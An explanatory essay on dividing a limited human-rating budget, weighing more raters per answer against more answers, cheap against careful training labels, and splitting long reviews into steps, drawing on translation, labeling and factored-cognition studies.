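Suppose raters score N answers out of 100, with K raters for each. Let σ_A² be the variance in true quality from one answer to the next, and σ_R² the variance that raters add when they judge the same answer. If all these deviations are independent,

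variance of the system's average score = σ_A²/N + σ_R²/(N × K).

Adding raters per answer shrinks only the second term of the variance, while adding answers shrinks both terms. With a fixed number of ratings B = N × K, the variance is (K × σ_A² + σ_R²)/B, which is lowest when one rater judges each answer (K = 1).

In the example, ten hours is enough for 300 two-minute ratings. If both standard deviations are 20 points, rating the 100 answers three times each gives an average with a standard error of 2.3 points. Having the system write another 200 answers and rating all 300 once lowers the standard error to 1.6 points. This assumes that new answers cost almost nothing, which is often true of an AI system's output. If questions are scarce because experts had to write them, the team may only be able to use its remaining hours to have more raters judge each answer.

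*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it is better to rate more documents once or fewer documents twice, using machine translation. Professional translators had marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, with three translators per document. The researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. For every pair of systems that differed significantly in one study, they counted how often a repeat of the study agreed on which was better. Agreement was consistently higher when studies rated each document once than when they rated half as many documents twice.

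Giving one rater all the systems' translations of the same document roughly doubled stability for English–German, compared with assigning translations at random. A harsh rater then lowers every system's score on that document without changing their order. This takes no extra rater time, so it is probably the first thing a team comparing systems should do.

Google's more recent advice depends on what the team wants to measure. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) too generally favor more items for checking how often a model matches the majority verdict, but they recommend more raters per item when the team wants to know whether the model reflects the range of people's opinions. They write that the usual one to five raters per item is often too few and that reliable results often take more than ten. They used simulations based on subjective tasks, such as deciding whether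 a comment is toxic.

More items can't replace more raters when the team wants to measure disagreement. For example, 60% of people might find each joke in one set acceptable, while in another set everyone accepts 60% of the jokes and nobody accepts the rest. With one rater per joke, both sets produce 60% approval, however many jokes the team adds. With two, the raters would disagree on 48% of the first set and none of the second. Measuring the split on each joke takes many more raters. If the true split is 60 to 40, the approval rate among five raters is typically off by about 22 points, and among 20 raters by about 11.

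The translation study did not need such detail because it ranked systems by their average scores. Its raters were also professionals with detailed guidelines. Riley and colleagues warn that the balance may differ for non-experts, citing earlier work with crowdworkers that called for at least 15 ratings per translation.

The formula above leaves out a rater's lasting harshness or leniency, which more answers won't average away if the same few people rate everything. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulated comparisons between a model that matched human ratings and a copy with 30% of its responses randomly altered. On a set of social media comments, 500 ratings seemed enough to tell the two apart by how often they matched the majority verdict. When the simulation accounted for the same people having rated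 batches of 20 comments, the comparison needed 2,500 ratings.

Their results also show that adding items is not always best when the goal is to match a majority. One rater per comment worked best on the social media comments, but 40 per conversation worked best on a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety. A few raters may not be enough to establish the majority view when opinion on many items is nearly evenly split.

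### Labels for training

A team training a model might do better with many quick labels than with a few careful ones, because occasional rating mistakes do little damage in training.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured this trade-off on yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks. They assumed a correct label cost $1 and an unreliable one 10 cents. They trained a language model first on the unreliable labels, then on the correct ones, and varied how much of the budget they spent on each.

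| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | none |

With a very small budget, it was best to buy only cheap labels, because a handful of accurate ones was too few for the model to learn the task. With a large budget, it was best to buy only accurate labels. For budgets in between, a mixture worked better than either kind alone. Cheap labels helped a lot at first, but once the model had learned most of what it could from them, accurate labels helped more per dollar. At a budget of $257, nine in ten labels were cheap, but they accounted for slightly less than half of the spending.

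Mallen and Belrose also tried using the good labels on the examples where the partly trained model's predictions were closest to 50–50. This is the third plan from the rating example, with the model's uncertainty in place of the rater's. It raised accuracy from 77% to 79% on a $257 budget, a difference within the range of random variation, and made no difference on a $1,025 budget. The team also has to wait for the first round of training before the careful labeling can start.

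In the rating example, a quick label takes two minutes and a careful one takes 20, so raters can produce 300 quick labels or 30 careful ones in ten hours. This is equivalent to a $30 budget in Mallen and Belrose's experiment. Their results suggest that, with a budget of that size, it is better to collect one quick label for each of 300 different answers.

The main weakness in this inference is that the cheap labels came from a small language model, not from people in a hurry. Hurried people may make the same mistakes as each other, and collecting more of their labels would then reinforce those mistakes. A team should probably keep some careful labels even on a small budget, if only to check whether the quick ones are wrong in a consistent direction. Another weakness is that the model partly knew the tasks from its earlier training. Larger models needed far fewer examples, and ten good ones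 were enough for GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to reach 92% on a set of exam questions. With such a model, ten hours of careful labeling might be plenty.

### Splitting one long task among many raters

All these plans work only if one person can judge an answer in the time available. If a proper review takes 50 hours, no way of dividing ten hours among whole reviews will produce one. A team might instead break the review into small steps and give each to a different person, an approach called factored cognition.

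The research organization Ought (2020) tested a version of this on claims about film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim using smaller claims supported by short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, and at least four judges rated every step. The method accepted a claim only if the combined ratings of every step were high enough. The experiment limited how much text judges saw, not how much time they had.

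Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the two-level arguments, the method was right on 34 of 49 claims (69%). It accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Requiring every step to pass makes such rejections likely. If an argument has four sound steps and judges approve each one 90% of the time, all four pass only 66% of the time.

Even the 69% is optimistic, because Ought chose the passing mark and the rule for combining ratings after seeing the data. Two other reasonable settings gave 59% and 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and two-level arguments were not clearly better than a single claim with quotations. Ought's own employees wrote the claims and arguments, and they knew the purpose of the experiment.

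Ought examined nine false claims that passed under one of these settings. In eight of them, judges had failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which fit the claim, but the full review made clear that they were adults. The clues were scattered across the review, so no short quotation could rebut the claim. A reviewer who sees only one function of a large program could, for the same reason, miss a security hole that arises from how two functions work together.

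The experiment didn't save rater time either. Each two-level argument took about 32 judgments. Even at one minute each, that is half an hour, far longer than it takes to read a one-page film review. Ought used short texts because experts could establish the right answers for them. It hoped to apply the method later to whole collections of books, where splitting the work could be worthwhile. The results neither support nor rule out that hope.

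Splitting work also means that people spend time catching up. If ten people share a 20-minute review and each needs one of their two minutes to understand what the others have done, half of the total time is spent catching up. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* reports one participant's recollection of a step that avoided this. A problem about prime numbers needed a fast primality test, which somebody could program in ten minutes without understanding the rest. The participant later began documenting personal projects differently so that they could be resumed faster.
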